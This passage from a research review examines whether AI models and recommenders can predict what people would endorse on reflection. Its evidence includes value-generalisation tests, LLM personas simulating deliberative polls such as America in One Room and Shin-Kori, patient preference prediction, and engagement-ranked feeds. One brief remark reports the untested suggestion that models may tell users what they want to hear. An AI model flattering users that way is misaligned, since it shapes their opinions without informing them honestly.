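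In the test, a model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always prefers the same value combined with the same surface feature. The values are moral duties, such as keeping promises, and broad social values, such as tradition. The surface features are stylistic, such as whether an AI tool addresses people formally. A language model suggested candidate features, and Ashkinaze and colleagues kept 20 that crowdworkers rated as shallow, roughly neutral and widely applicable. They liken the values to second-order desires and the surface features to first-order ones.

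In one item, "user4343" chooses between two AI tools for analysing legal contracts. The user picks option A in every example, and then the pairing changes.

| Stage | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harming people, adapts to its user | Corrects past errors, always works the same way |
| Test | Avoids harming people, always works the same way | Corrects past errors, adapts to its user |

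In the test, a model that has learned the value predicts A, while one that has learned the surface feature predicts B. A model's value-generalisation rate is the share of test questions on which it follows the value. Random guessing would give 0.50.

The nine models, all from 2024 and early 2025, averaged 0.30. All scored below chance, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall, and the smaller model scored higher in three of five comparisons within the same family. For example, the small version of Llama 3 scored 0.37 and the large one 0.24.

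Telling the models to generalise the value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because they often mentioned the surface features in their reasoning. The rate was 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, and lowest for fidelity and self-improvement. Models tended to generalise values they rated as unpopular and distinctive.

Ashkinaze and colleagues checked with human participants that the options made sense. In one check, participants were told which value a user preferred and predicted which of two options the user would choose. They picked the option with that value in 91% of 200 trials. In another, they correctly matched options to the values and features they were meant to express in 98% of 210 trials. These results show that people can recognise the values in the text, but they aren't human scores on the models' task, because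 the participants already knew the user's value and the models had to infer it.

### Whether choosing the surface feature is a mistake

The examples fit both explanations equally well, so they give a model no reason to prefer one. In terms of probability:

odds after the examples = odds before × (chance of these choices if the value matters ÷ chance if the feature matters)

The user would make the same choices in either case, so the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds never change. This may explain why more examples didn't help. The rate was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with 20 or 40. A model's answer depends on its prior about what people care about, which is a small-scale version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

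It may be reasonable to expect people to care about the surface feature. Somebody who uses a contract tool every day might care a lot about whether it adapts to them, and much less about how it trades off two goals that both sound worthy. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based prediction isn't always the reasonable one, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw rate. They also describe their design as a worst case. In real life, a person would eventually visit a talkative surgeon or a curt family doctor, and the assistant could learn from that.

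User4343 is also fictional. Ashkinaze and colleagues constructed the user's choices to fit a formula, so nobody can check whether adaptability or avoiding harm motivated them.

Even with explicit instructions, which remove the ambiguity, the models followed the value only a third of the time. Yet they did well when Ashkinaze and colleagues gave them the same checks as the human participants, which named the values involved. So the models seem to have trouble noticing which value a series of choices has in common. An assistant with the same weakness would struggle to learn what someone endorses just by watching them, even if it could apply the person's values once it knew them.

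The test question asks which option the user would "more likely choose", so a low score could reflect good predictions of behaviour if people really do choose by surface features much of the time. A test of endorsement would have to ask which option the user would stand by, and would need a real user to answer.

### Thirteen choices or a written instruction

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares what a model learns from real people's choices with what it learns from their own descriptions of what they want. In the motivating example, a traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover. The traveller would have ruled out such a ticket but didn't think to say so.

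In the experiment, 267 people in the United States chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. With those choices still in view, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They then made 13 new choices themselves. People had a reason to write useful instructions because one lottery counted for real money, and either the person or an agent might have picked it. Ellis and Huang ran the agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and measured how many of the new choices each agent predicted.

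| Source of the prediction | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Claude, nothing about the person | 65% |
| Claude, the person's written instructions | 71% |
| Claude, instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| Claude, the 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic formula fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The three-point advantage of choices over written instructions is small but statistically reliable. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as neither was an easy one. Claude did almost as well with its own summary of the choices as with the choices themselves, so the information can be put into words, but people seem to have trouble doing so. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's.

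People also couldn't reliably tell which agent served them better. The agent based on their choices did better for 46% of them, the agent based on their instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Of the people for whom one agent was better, 56% picked that agent when they had to hand their decisions to one of the two, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

The written instructions worked worst for people whose choices departed from the textbook theory of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. (The prizes here are invented, but the chances come from the experiment.) According to the theory, the preference shouldn't change, because the second pair only divides both chances by four. Each extra departure of this general kind lowered the accuracy of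 the instructions by 4.1 points and that of the choices by 2.6.

Those departures show why the target is still behaviour. Someone might write "always take the option worth more on average" and then keep taking the safe option in the second set. By Ellis and Huang's measure, the instruction is a bad guide. But the person may have written down the rule they want to follow, so the agent that obeyed it would have been closer to what they endorse. Or the rule may have been a poor attempt to describe a considered dislike of risk. The match rate is the same in both cases, and nobody asked the participants after the second set which choices they would keep.

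Ellis and Huang mention the problem themselves. They suggest studying settings where temptation or a wish to look good makes people's words differ from their choices, and note that a person's true preferences may then be unclear. They also didn't repeat any question exactly, so the 74% can't be corrected for how consistently people answer the same question.

Their data show that models differ in whether they rely on words or choices when the two conflict. The two Claude agents made different predictions in 25% of cases. When Claude had both the instructions and the choices, its prediction matched the instructions in 67% of these cases. For GPT-5.4, the figure was 49% of its own conflicts. Ellis and Huang connect this to differences in post-training, which is plausible but untested. If a user's instructions are "remind me to stop at eleven" but their past choices point the other way, which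 one the assistant follows might depend on who developed it.

A model could ask people about important things they leave out of their instructions. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) let four models ask up to ten questions to uncover a user's unstated preferences. In one example, a user who wanted restaurants in Mumbai avoided spicy food. One model asked broad questions and found this out on its third try, while another first asked four questions about regional dishes and festivals. Success ranged from 32% to 98% across all the tasks, which included a guessing game and writing summaries to a user's taste. However, GPT-4o played the users, with fixed preferences and truthful answers. Real people may not have fixed preferences or answer truthfully, as the experiments on question wording suggest.

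### Agreeing with a description of oneself

People can also check what a program has inferred about them. Wojtowicz and colleagues had 450 people judge moral dilemmas and 449 choose films. Their program predicted choices from ten themes and, after each choice, showed some participants its guesses about three themes. One group could keep or delete each guess. Another could adjust it on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The table shows how much these corrections improved predictions of choices the program hadn't seen, and how strongly participants preferred the corrected summary of their tastes to the uncorrected one. Preference is an average on a six-point scale, and positive numbers favour the corrected summary.

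| Study and type of correction | Change in accuracy | Preference for corrected summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, delete | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, adjust | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, delete | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Films, adjust | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

Only the deletions for films failed to improve predictions. But accuracy and preference don't rise together. The corrections that improved accuracy most produced the weakest preference, and people who chose films liked their corrected summaries about twice as much as people who judged dilemmas did.

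Participants also rated individual predictions, mostly for pairs of options on which the corrected and uncorrected models disagreed. They judged the corrected model's predictions more accurate in all four groups, including the one where the correction hadn't improved accuracy over all choices. Each person rated only one prediction from each model, and the program favoured pairs on which one model was confident, so these ratings may not match accuracy over all choices.

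People may have preferred the corrected summary partly because they had just helped write it. Someone who deletes "you love action films" will prefer a profile without it, even if they keep choosing action films. For dilemmas, the summaries participants saw also gave more weight to their corrections than did the settings that later predicted best. Relying more on what people say about themselves can therefore make a profile more agreeable to them but worse at predicting what they choose.

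Letting people edit their profiles could make predictions of what they endorse better or worse. A person who deletes "you love action films" may be rejecting the habit, or may only be embarrassed by it. To find out which, a researcher would have to show the person their choices and the edited profile, let some time pass, and ask which one they want a recommender to follow.

The dilemma study comes a little nearer to endorsement in another way, because participants chose the action that was "more ethical or understandable", not the one they would take. The ten themes helped slightly more with predicting these judgements than with predicting film choices, so the method can predict more than what people feel like doing. Comparing the two studies can't measure the gap between behaviour and endorsement, because the people and topics were different and the judgements were immediate.

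### Choosing between whole lives

People are less likely to answer on impulse when asked which life they would want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story described someone's work, family, friends and death in several paragraphs. The researchers randomly varied details such as income, age at death and whether the work was hard. They analysed 29,748 choices by 2,907 people and gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, which couldn't have memorised the human results because they weren't public at the time.

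| Comparison | Correlation | Approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 answering directly, and a person | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 reasoning first, and a person | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicts a person's choice better than a random stranger's choice does. Its normalised accuracy is about 0.91, but the stranger's is already 0.82, so the model's high score doesn't show that it had detailed information about these people.

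Abdel Haq and colleagues use a simple model to separate random answers from real differences in preference. Suppose a person picks at random with probability *e* and otherwise follows a real preference. Two answers by the same person then have a correlation of (1 − *e*)². Setting this equal to 0.49 gives *e* = 0.30, so people behave as if they answered at random about 30% of the time. Strangers agree less than this noise alone would predict, so their preferences differ too. On average, about 80% of people truly prefer one life in a pair and 20% the other.

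GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first. Even if it had identified that preference in every pair, its correlation with people's choices would have been only about 0.39. Nearly all of its success can therefore come from predicting what most Americans prefer.

Telling GPT-5.4 a person's age, gender, marital status and number of children did not meaningfully improve the results, and neither did adding their answers to eight questions about attitudes to things such as risk, money and long life. Abdel Haq and colleagues write that recovering a specific individual's preferences is beyond what they can establish. The digital twins also gained little from hundreds of answers.

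GPT-5.4 captured how much people as a group valued different lives, as well as which lives they preferred. Abdel Haq and colleagues calculated how much income each of 28 basic stories was worth to people and to the model, setting aside the details they had varied at random. When the model answered directly, its values were closely related to people's, and a difference worth 10% more income to people was worth about the same to the model. Its valuations of a longer life and of hardship at work were within 50% of people's. When it used reasoning, these two valuations were off by 50% to 150%, although reasoning improved its predictions of individual choices. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that such trade-offs may depend more on feeling than on deliberation.

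These answers are stated preferences, but they have some features of reflective ones. No episode was about to start, the stories gave plenty of relevant detail, and the typical participant spent 2.2 minutes on each pair. Abdel Haq and colleagues also argue that people's writing may sometimes reveal more about the lives they want than their behaviour does, because temptation and inattention distort behaviour. The results give this hopeful view of training on text some support for common preferences.

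These experiments don't show whether people would stand by the inferred preferences. A participant may choose the longer life because a number like 88 is easier to compare than the quality of a marriage. If most participants do this, a model that matches them has learned the shortcut. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish recovered preferences from shared biases, and propose testing models in cases where researchers already know how people's answers go wrong.

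### When patients cannot answer

Doctors and relatives already have to predict what another person would endorse. When a patient can no longer make decisions, a relative or other surrogate often decides for them. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains that, under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should try to decide as the patient would if able. This resembles a reflective preference because it concerns what the patient would choose under better conditions than their actual ones.

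Human surrogates aren't very good at predicting patients' wishes. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, cite research in which surrogates misrepresented those wishes in about a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* puts their accuracy at no better than chance. This may be partly because surrogates project their own views. In a study of patients with dementia, surrogates' own values seemed to affect whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment (*Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients*, Psychiatric News, October 2026).

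A statistical program can do slightly better. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, one on information likely to be in medical records, and one on richer data about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. These were not language models, but unlike most of the other studies, this one compared the models' predictions with those of someone who knows the person well.

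At 70.6% accuracy, nearly three in ten predictions were wrong. How much of that accuracy came from information about individuals depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, predicting "yes" for everyone would be 65% accurate. A partner who predicts less accurately overall might still know about an unusual wish that a program trained on the population would miss.

Sim and colleagues had fifteen people aged 40 or over each train an agent based on GPT-4o to represent them, then consider five situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with relatives in disagreement. The people and their agents agreed 86.7% of the time. That is well above the Swiss figure, but the two aren't comparable because the group was tiny, participants had entered their preferences shortly before the agent used them, and no relative made predictions for the same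 people.

In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly predicted 80% of choices about kidney transplants after seeing five earlier choices. But the 605 patients were synthetic, generated by a statistical model of real patients' answers. The result shows that GPT-4 can pick up the patterns in that model, but provides little evidence about what a real patient would want.

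Even the studies of real people predict what they say in advance, usually while they can still speak for themselves, and their wishes may change once they are ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. A program could predict a patient's earlier answer perfectly and still be wrong about what the patient wants now. If some of those patients changed their minds because they had learned what the illness was like, their later answers might be better informed, and the program would be wrong because it had learned to predict the earlier ones.

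## Predicting how opinions change after deliberation

Patients sometimes change their minds about treatment once they know what an illness is like, but researchers can't make people ill to test predictions about such changes. Opinions on public policy are easier to study. Deliberative polls are among the few sources of data in which the same people answer the same question before and after reflecting on it carefully.

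### What a deliberative poll records

The poll that researchers have used most to test language models is America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Participants filled in a questionnaire, then received briefings, checked by experts with opposing views, that gave the best arguments for and against 47 proposals. They talked in moderated groups of about 13 and put questions to panels of experts who disagreed. On the last day they answered the questionnaire again in private. Nobody had to reach agreement or vote. A control group of 844 people answered the questions twice without attending.

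Some opinions changed a lot. Before the weekend, 65% of Republicans wanted the United States to accept fewer refugees, and afterwards 34% did. The share of Democrats who opposed this rose from 58% to 75%. The control group's opinions hardly changed, so neither the news nor answering twice explains the shifts.

A deliberative poll measures reflective preference only roughly. *Deliberative Distortions* describes the ideal as the attitudes people would hold with "unlimited information and thought", but warns that group dynamics may lead participants to converge on one attitude for reasons other than information or thought. Private questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform but may not remove it.

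The new opinions also faded. In Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, the same participants answered the policy questions again ten months later. They had moved much of the way back, and compared with the control group the long-term effects "appear to wash out". Fishkin and colleagues don't think this matters for public consultation, where the point is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. It matters more to someone who wants to know what a participant endorses. Her answer on the last day is the considered one if she later forgot the arguments, but not if she thought it over at home and decided that the weekend had carried her away, in which case the later answer is. The weekend did have some lasting effect. A year later, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group.

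A larger limitation is that these polls record what people think governments and companies should do about refugees, taxes or nuclear power, not their ideals for their own lives. An opinion on the estate tax involves no temptation, unlike many personal habits, so a model that predicts such opinions well might not predict which habits people would endorse for themselves.

### Simulating America in One Room

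In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested whether language models could reproduce the changes in Dallas. They created a *persona* for each of the 526 participants by telling a model to answer as someone with that participant's party, age, income, state and nine other attributes. The model answered each question on a scale from 0 to 10, then answered it again with briefing material placed before the question and without access to its first answer. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions as each of the 526 participants. The other models answered 20 questions, and three of those models did so for only 100 participants.

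The main results concern five statements about supporters of the other party, such as "They are not thinking clearly." A positive change means more hostility.

| Source of the answers | Personas | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The real participants | – | −0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 |

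Participants became slightly less hostile after deliberation. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. The personas of Claude, Gemini and Llama became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the participants did, and DeepSeek's hardly changed. Predicting no change would have been more accurate than any of the five models.

The factor of five to seven is too high, however. One of the five statements is positive, saying that the other side has "good reasons", and participants agreed with it 1.01 points more after the weekend. Wali and Tayyab averaged this rise in as if it were an increase in hostility, which cancels about half of the improvement on the other four statements. With that item reversed, the participants' change is −0.62 and Gemini's is −1.31, so Gemini's change is about twice as large as theirs, not six and a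 half times. The ratios for Claude and Llama probably shrink too, since they have the same human figure as the denominator. GPT-5.1 still changes in the wrong direction, by +0.53.

The wording may also have contributed to the models' errors. The original questions referred to "those people", which participants understood from context to mean the other party. When Wali and Tayyab named the party and left out independents, Gemini's change was only −0.34, while GPT-5.1's was still +0.24. So GPT-5.1's error looks more robust than Gemini's.

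### What moved the personas

To test whether the arguments caused these changes, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on topics like the history of pasta and the rules of chess. With these articles, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both gave a drop in hostility of 0.75. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's hostility, and that the model defaults to a stereotype of partisans as people who dislike the other side.

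The experiment also shows that a persona's answer may change for reasons that have little to do with reflection. Reading an article about pasta warmed the personas toward their opponents more than a weekend of discussion warmed real people, at least on the published scoring. If any long text before the question has this effect, the political briefing itself accounts for a change of about −0.61 in Gemini (−1.36 minus −0.75) and +1.25 in GPT-5.1. In that case, Gemini's excess is mostly a side effect of the prompt, and GPT-5.1's error is larger than it appears.

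Comparing the models with the participants is somewhat unfair, because the participants did far more than read. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only information changed their opinions little, if at all. They also expected that information alone could harden partisans' views. DeepSeek's near-zero change might therefore be a decent prediction for someone who only read the briefing. Even GPT-5.1's change might not be absurd, although Wali and Tayyab cite a large study that found almost no such backfire. When Wali and Tayyab added a simulated discussion, GPT-5.1's change fell to +0.17, but Gemini's overshoot grew from 6.5 to 18 times the published human figure.

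Views on policy proposals are closer to considered opinion than feelings about the other party are, and GPT-5.1 predicted changes in them better. Its average moved in the opposite direction from the participants' on 12 of 47 policy questions, compared with four of the five questions about opponents. That difference could be partly luck because there were so few questions about opponents.

Averages also hide most of the change in individual opinions. A typical participant's answer to a policy question moved by about two points, but moves in opposite directions largely cancelled out. On the questions about opponents, when both a GPT-5.1 persona and the person it imitated changed their answers, they moved in opposite directions 52.6% of the time, which is close to chance. Thirteen attributes may be too few to predict who will find which argument convincing, and some of the participants' movement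 is presumably unpredictable noise.

### Changing position without hearing anyone

A simulated discussion can look convincing even if what the speakers hear has little effect on it. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, using six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, and 640 Korean personas.

They first compared the personas' opinions with two national surveys and found a poor match. On eight policy questions, the share of GPT-6-sol's personas taking a given side differed from the public's by an average of 31 percentage points. For example, all of its personas preferred flexible working hours for parents to a higher cap on parental-leave pay, while the public split 61 to 39. The other models were off by 23 to 31 points. When one demographic group favoured a policy more than another in the surveys, GPT-6-sol's personas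 got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51. Adding a detailed life story to the demographic facts didn't help.

Jang and colleagues then put the personas in groups of six, three on each side of a question, and had them discuss it for three rounds. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of the personas changed sides. The discussions were respectful, and the personas increasingly responded to each other's points.

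In the control condition, which the researchers call a *sealed monologue*, each persona spoke for three rounds but saw only its own earlier remarks. Between 39% and 44% still changed sides, and the groups' final positions were nearly the same as when the personas heard one another. For instance, an average of 5.7 of GPT-6-sol's six personas ended up putting the environment before economic growth in both conditions. Hearing the others made a small difference, mostly on the one question where the personas initially disagreed.

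A sentence in the first-round prompt reminding each persona of its starting position had more effect on whether personas changed sides than the discussion did. With the reminder, almost none of GPT-6-sol's personas changed sides, and the other models' personas also did so much less often.

The predictions could still be right despite the result of this control, because a person might also reach a considered view by thinking alone, and a forecast can get someone's final opinion right without reproducing how they reached it. But if discussion causes most of the opinion change in real deliberative polls, as the earlier experiments with information alone suggest, a model that reaches the same result with or without discussion is unlikely to predict when a discussion will change people's minds. Researchers need a real poll to check whether the predicted final opinions are right.

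### The Shin-Kori nuclear poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers released the individual answers to the first survey, and Jang and colleagues used 498 of these records to build agents. Each agent had a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. They chose the records so that the mix of initial opinions matched the panel's. The agents answered before receiving any information, again after reading two short summaries of the arguments, and again after three rounds of discussion. The table shows the share who favoured resuming construction among those who chose a side.

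| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | **57.0%** | **59.3%** | **59.2%** |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

Information made the panel slightly more favourable to the reactors but made five of the six models less favourable. Discussion changed the panel's split by a tenth of a point and some models' splits by up to 18 points. All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the panel recommended resuming it. Their final errors ranged from 10 to 29 points. A forecast that repeated the panel's first result would have been about 2 points off.

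The models were already wrong before deliberation began. Their average error was about 17 points before any information and 18 points after the discussion, so these results don't show that models predict people's initial opinions well and fail only at predicting how they change. DeepSeek V4.1 got the overall change almost right, with a rise of 1.9 points against the panel's 2.2, but missed the level of support by 25 to 29 points at every stage. Qwen 3.8 Flash had the largest error at the start. Its personas started far too high and then moved 46 points in the wrong direction, which cut its error in half.

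The first survey also doesn't measure behaviour, because it records what people said about the reactors before they had studied the question. The poll therefore compares predictions of stated opinion with predictions of considered opinion. The America in One Room test has the same limitation.

In the first survey, the models usually identified which groups were more favourable to nuclear power, but they did not accurately predict overall public support. Where two groups, such as men and women or supporters of different parties, differed by more than five points, the models identified the more favourable group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons.

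Although the split was stable, the undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. Support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. When Jang and colleagues let the agents reserve judgement, every model produced fewer undecided agents after the discussion, and GPT-4.1-mini came fairly close to the panel, going from 37% to 9%. So the models predicted that people would make up their minds, but not which way they would go. Between 13% and 29% of the agents would still have had to change their final answers to match the panel.

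### Whether a better test would help the models

Telling each agent which side its real counterpart had first taken improved the final results, which then ranged from 43% to 54% in favour of resuming. The improvement came mostly from agents repeating what they were told. When the reminder conflicted with the position an agent had reached after reading the summaries, the agent ended on the reminder's side at least 88% of the time. An assistant that knows a user's current opinion could similarly predict that reflection won't change it. That prediction would often be right, but it would be wrong when reflection does change the user's opinion, which is when predicting endorsement is most useful.

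The agents' responses to an argument also depended heavily on its stated source. Jang and colleagues showed each agent the same argument against its position under different labels. When the label said the argument was the agent's own last remark, 81% to 93% switched sides. For GPT-6-sol, the share was 74.5% with no label, 33.5% when the argument was attributed to an expert and 18.1% when it was attributed to another participant. Few people would abandon a position because someone told them they had just argued against it, though they may well discount what strangers say.

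Some of the failure may come from the set-up. The agents got two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, while the panel had study materials, presentations and a three-day session with experts. A differently written summary of the risks might have moved the agents less. The agents also ran with their reasoning turned off, like the models in the America in One Room test, and that seems poorly suited to testing predictions about reflection.

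Both studies also had models act as one participant after another instead of asking them to forecast the result. Role-play can perform worse than a direct question, as it did when GPT-4o simulated a survey's respondents one by one. All six models in the Shin-Kori study gave the real outcome when Jang and colleagues asked about it directly, but their simulations produced the opposite one. The direct answers came only from memory of a famous poll, so a fair test would ask for a forecast of a poll held after the model's training and compare it with a forecast of no change.

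New polls of this kind may become cheaper. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether online groups with an automated moderator can produce some of the same effects as in-person meetings.

### Opinions that change in conversation with a model

A model that can't predict considered opinion might still help people reach it. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest talked about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, about half on politics and half on how chatbots should behave. Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average change in opinion on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

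Where a poll had made people more favourable to a proposal, discussing the subject with a model for ten minutes tended to do so too, both for the political proposals and for those about chatbots. This relationship did not appear among people who had talked to a model about travel, so the effect came from discussing the subject rather than from using a chatbot or answering the questions twice. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The changes were smaller than in experiments where researchers told models to persuade people.

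These results concern influence, and Hewitt and colleagues didn't ask the models to predict anything. A model may move someone towards the opinion she would hold after a weekend of discussion just by telling her relevant facts, even if it can't predict that opinion. This suggests that an assistant that is unsure what its user would endorse could supply the facts, discuss them and ask again instead of guessing.

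Whether a person's new opinion counts as considered depends on how the conversation changed it. In the original polls, the average difference between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. It didn't shrink at all after conversations with models, which gives a reason to doubt that the new opinions are considered. Individual opinions also became slightly more spread out, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, but they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that meeting opponents affects people in a way that reading their arguments doesn't, as Fishkin and colleagues argued about Dallas.

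Participants' impressions of the conversations poorly predicted how much the conversations changed their opinions. They rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 much lower on most of these measures, but the six models changed opinions by similar amounts.

Comparing a model's influence with the results of a deliberative poll can't prove that the influence is good or bad. Someone has to choose what goes into the briefings, and public opinion may have moved since the polls, which took place between 2019 and 2023. A model could also give a user a better argument than anyone thought of at the time. Hewitt and colleagues accept these limits and advise developers against training models to match the polls.

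### Forecasting values over decades

Some researchers hope to predict considered values by forecasting how a whole society's values will develop. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, tried this with the General Social Survey. Given data up to 2010, an older OpenAI model predicted the 2024 answers to 16 questions with an average error of 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. But the model's training data ran to 2021, so it may already have included much of the trend.

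A cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training ended before the 2024 survey. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, but the share fell to 55%. Assuming no change would have halved the error. This is one question, and the survey had partly moved online in the meantime, which can alter answers on sensitive subjects.

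Even an accurate forecast of this kind wouldn't be a forecast of what people would endorse, because opinions shift over decades not only when people think again but also because of political campaigns and the deaths of older people. Ghenis is more interested in what people would value if they were free from scarcity, and points out that 67% of the richest quarter of Americans accept same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter. But richer people also tend to have more education, and the survey can't show whether more of the poorest quarter would accept same-sex relations if they had more money and time to think.

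## Deployed systems where engagement and endorsement come apart

When a feed or chatbot acts on a prediction about people, the prediction affects what they see next, so an error can harm them in a way that a wrong forecast of a deliberative poll does not. Social media companies mostly predict engagement, such as clicks, viewing time and replies. Several studies have compared what deployed or experimental systems deliver with what users say they want, how they feel weeks later and what they regret.

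### Twitter's feed in 2023

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited the ranking with 806 users that February. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown each user, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

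The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the typical ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The users had chosen the accounts in the chronological feed themselves, so a taste for following angry people can't explain the difference.

Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, users wanted the tweets in the ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement was some guide to their tastes. But they wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore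 fitted what users did better than what they said they wanted, at least on politics.

Milli and colleagues simulated one remedy, ranking tweets by what users say they want. From the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated, they kept the ten that the user most wanted to see. The new feeds were happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

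Someone who enjoys seeing opponents mocked may say yes to more of it, then feel differently after spending a weekend with some of those opponents, as the participants in Dallas did. The lopsided result may also partly reflect the small choice of tweets. Twitter had picked half of them for engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the feed filling up with tweets from the reader's own side.

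The audit tested a recommender, not a language model, and it covered one platform over about two weeks. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that the ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about the other party after up to three months, so the harm to users' attitudes may not last. More recent research has studied regret as well as immediate preferences. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots, interpreted by a language model. People regretted sessions most when they had strayed from what they opened the app to do, which happened in about 60% of sessions.

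### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Chatbots can also be more appealing in the moment than over a month. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,028 British adults. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

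The trial uses a distinction between *liking* and *wanting* from research on addiction, in which people can want something more and more while enjoying it less. The researchers measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was, and wanting by asking once a week how sad participants felt that the week's conversations were over.

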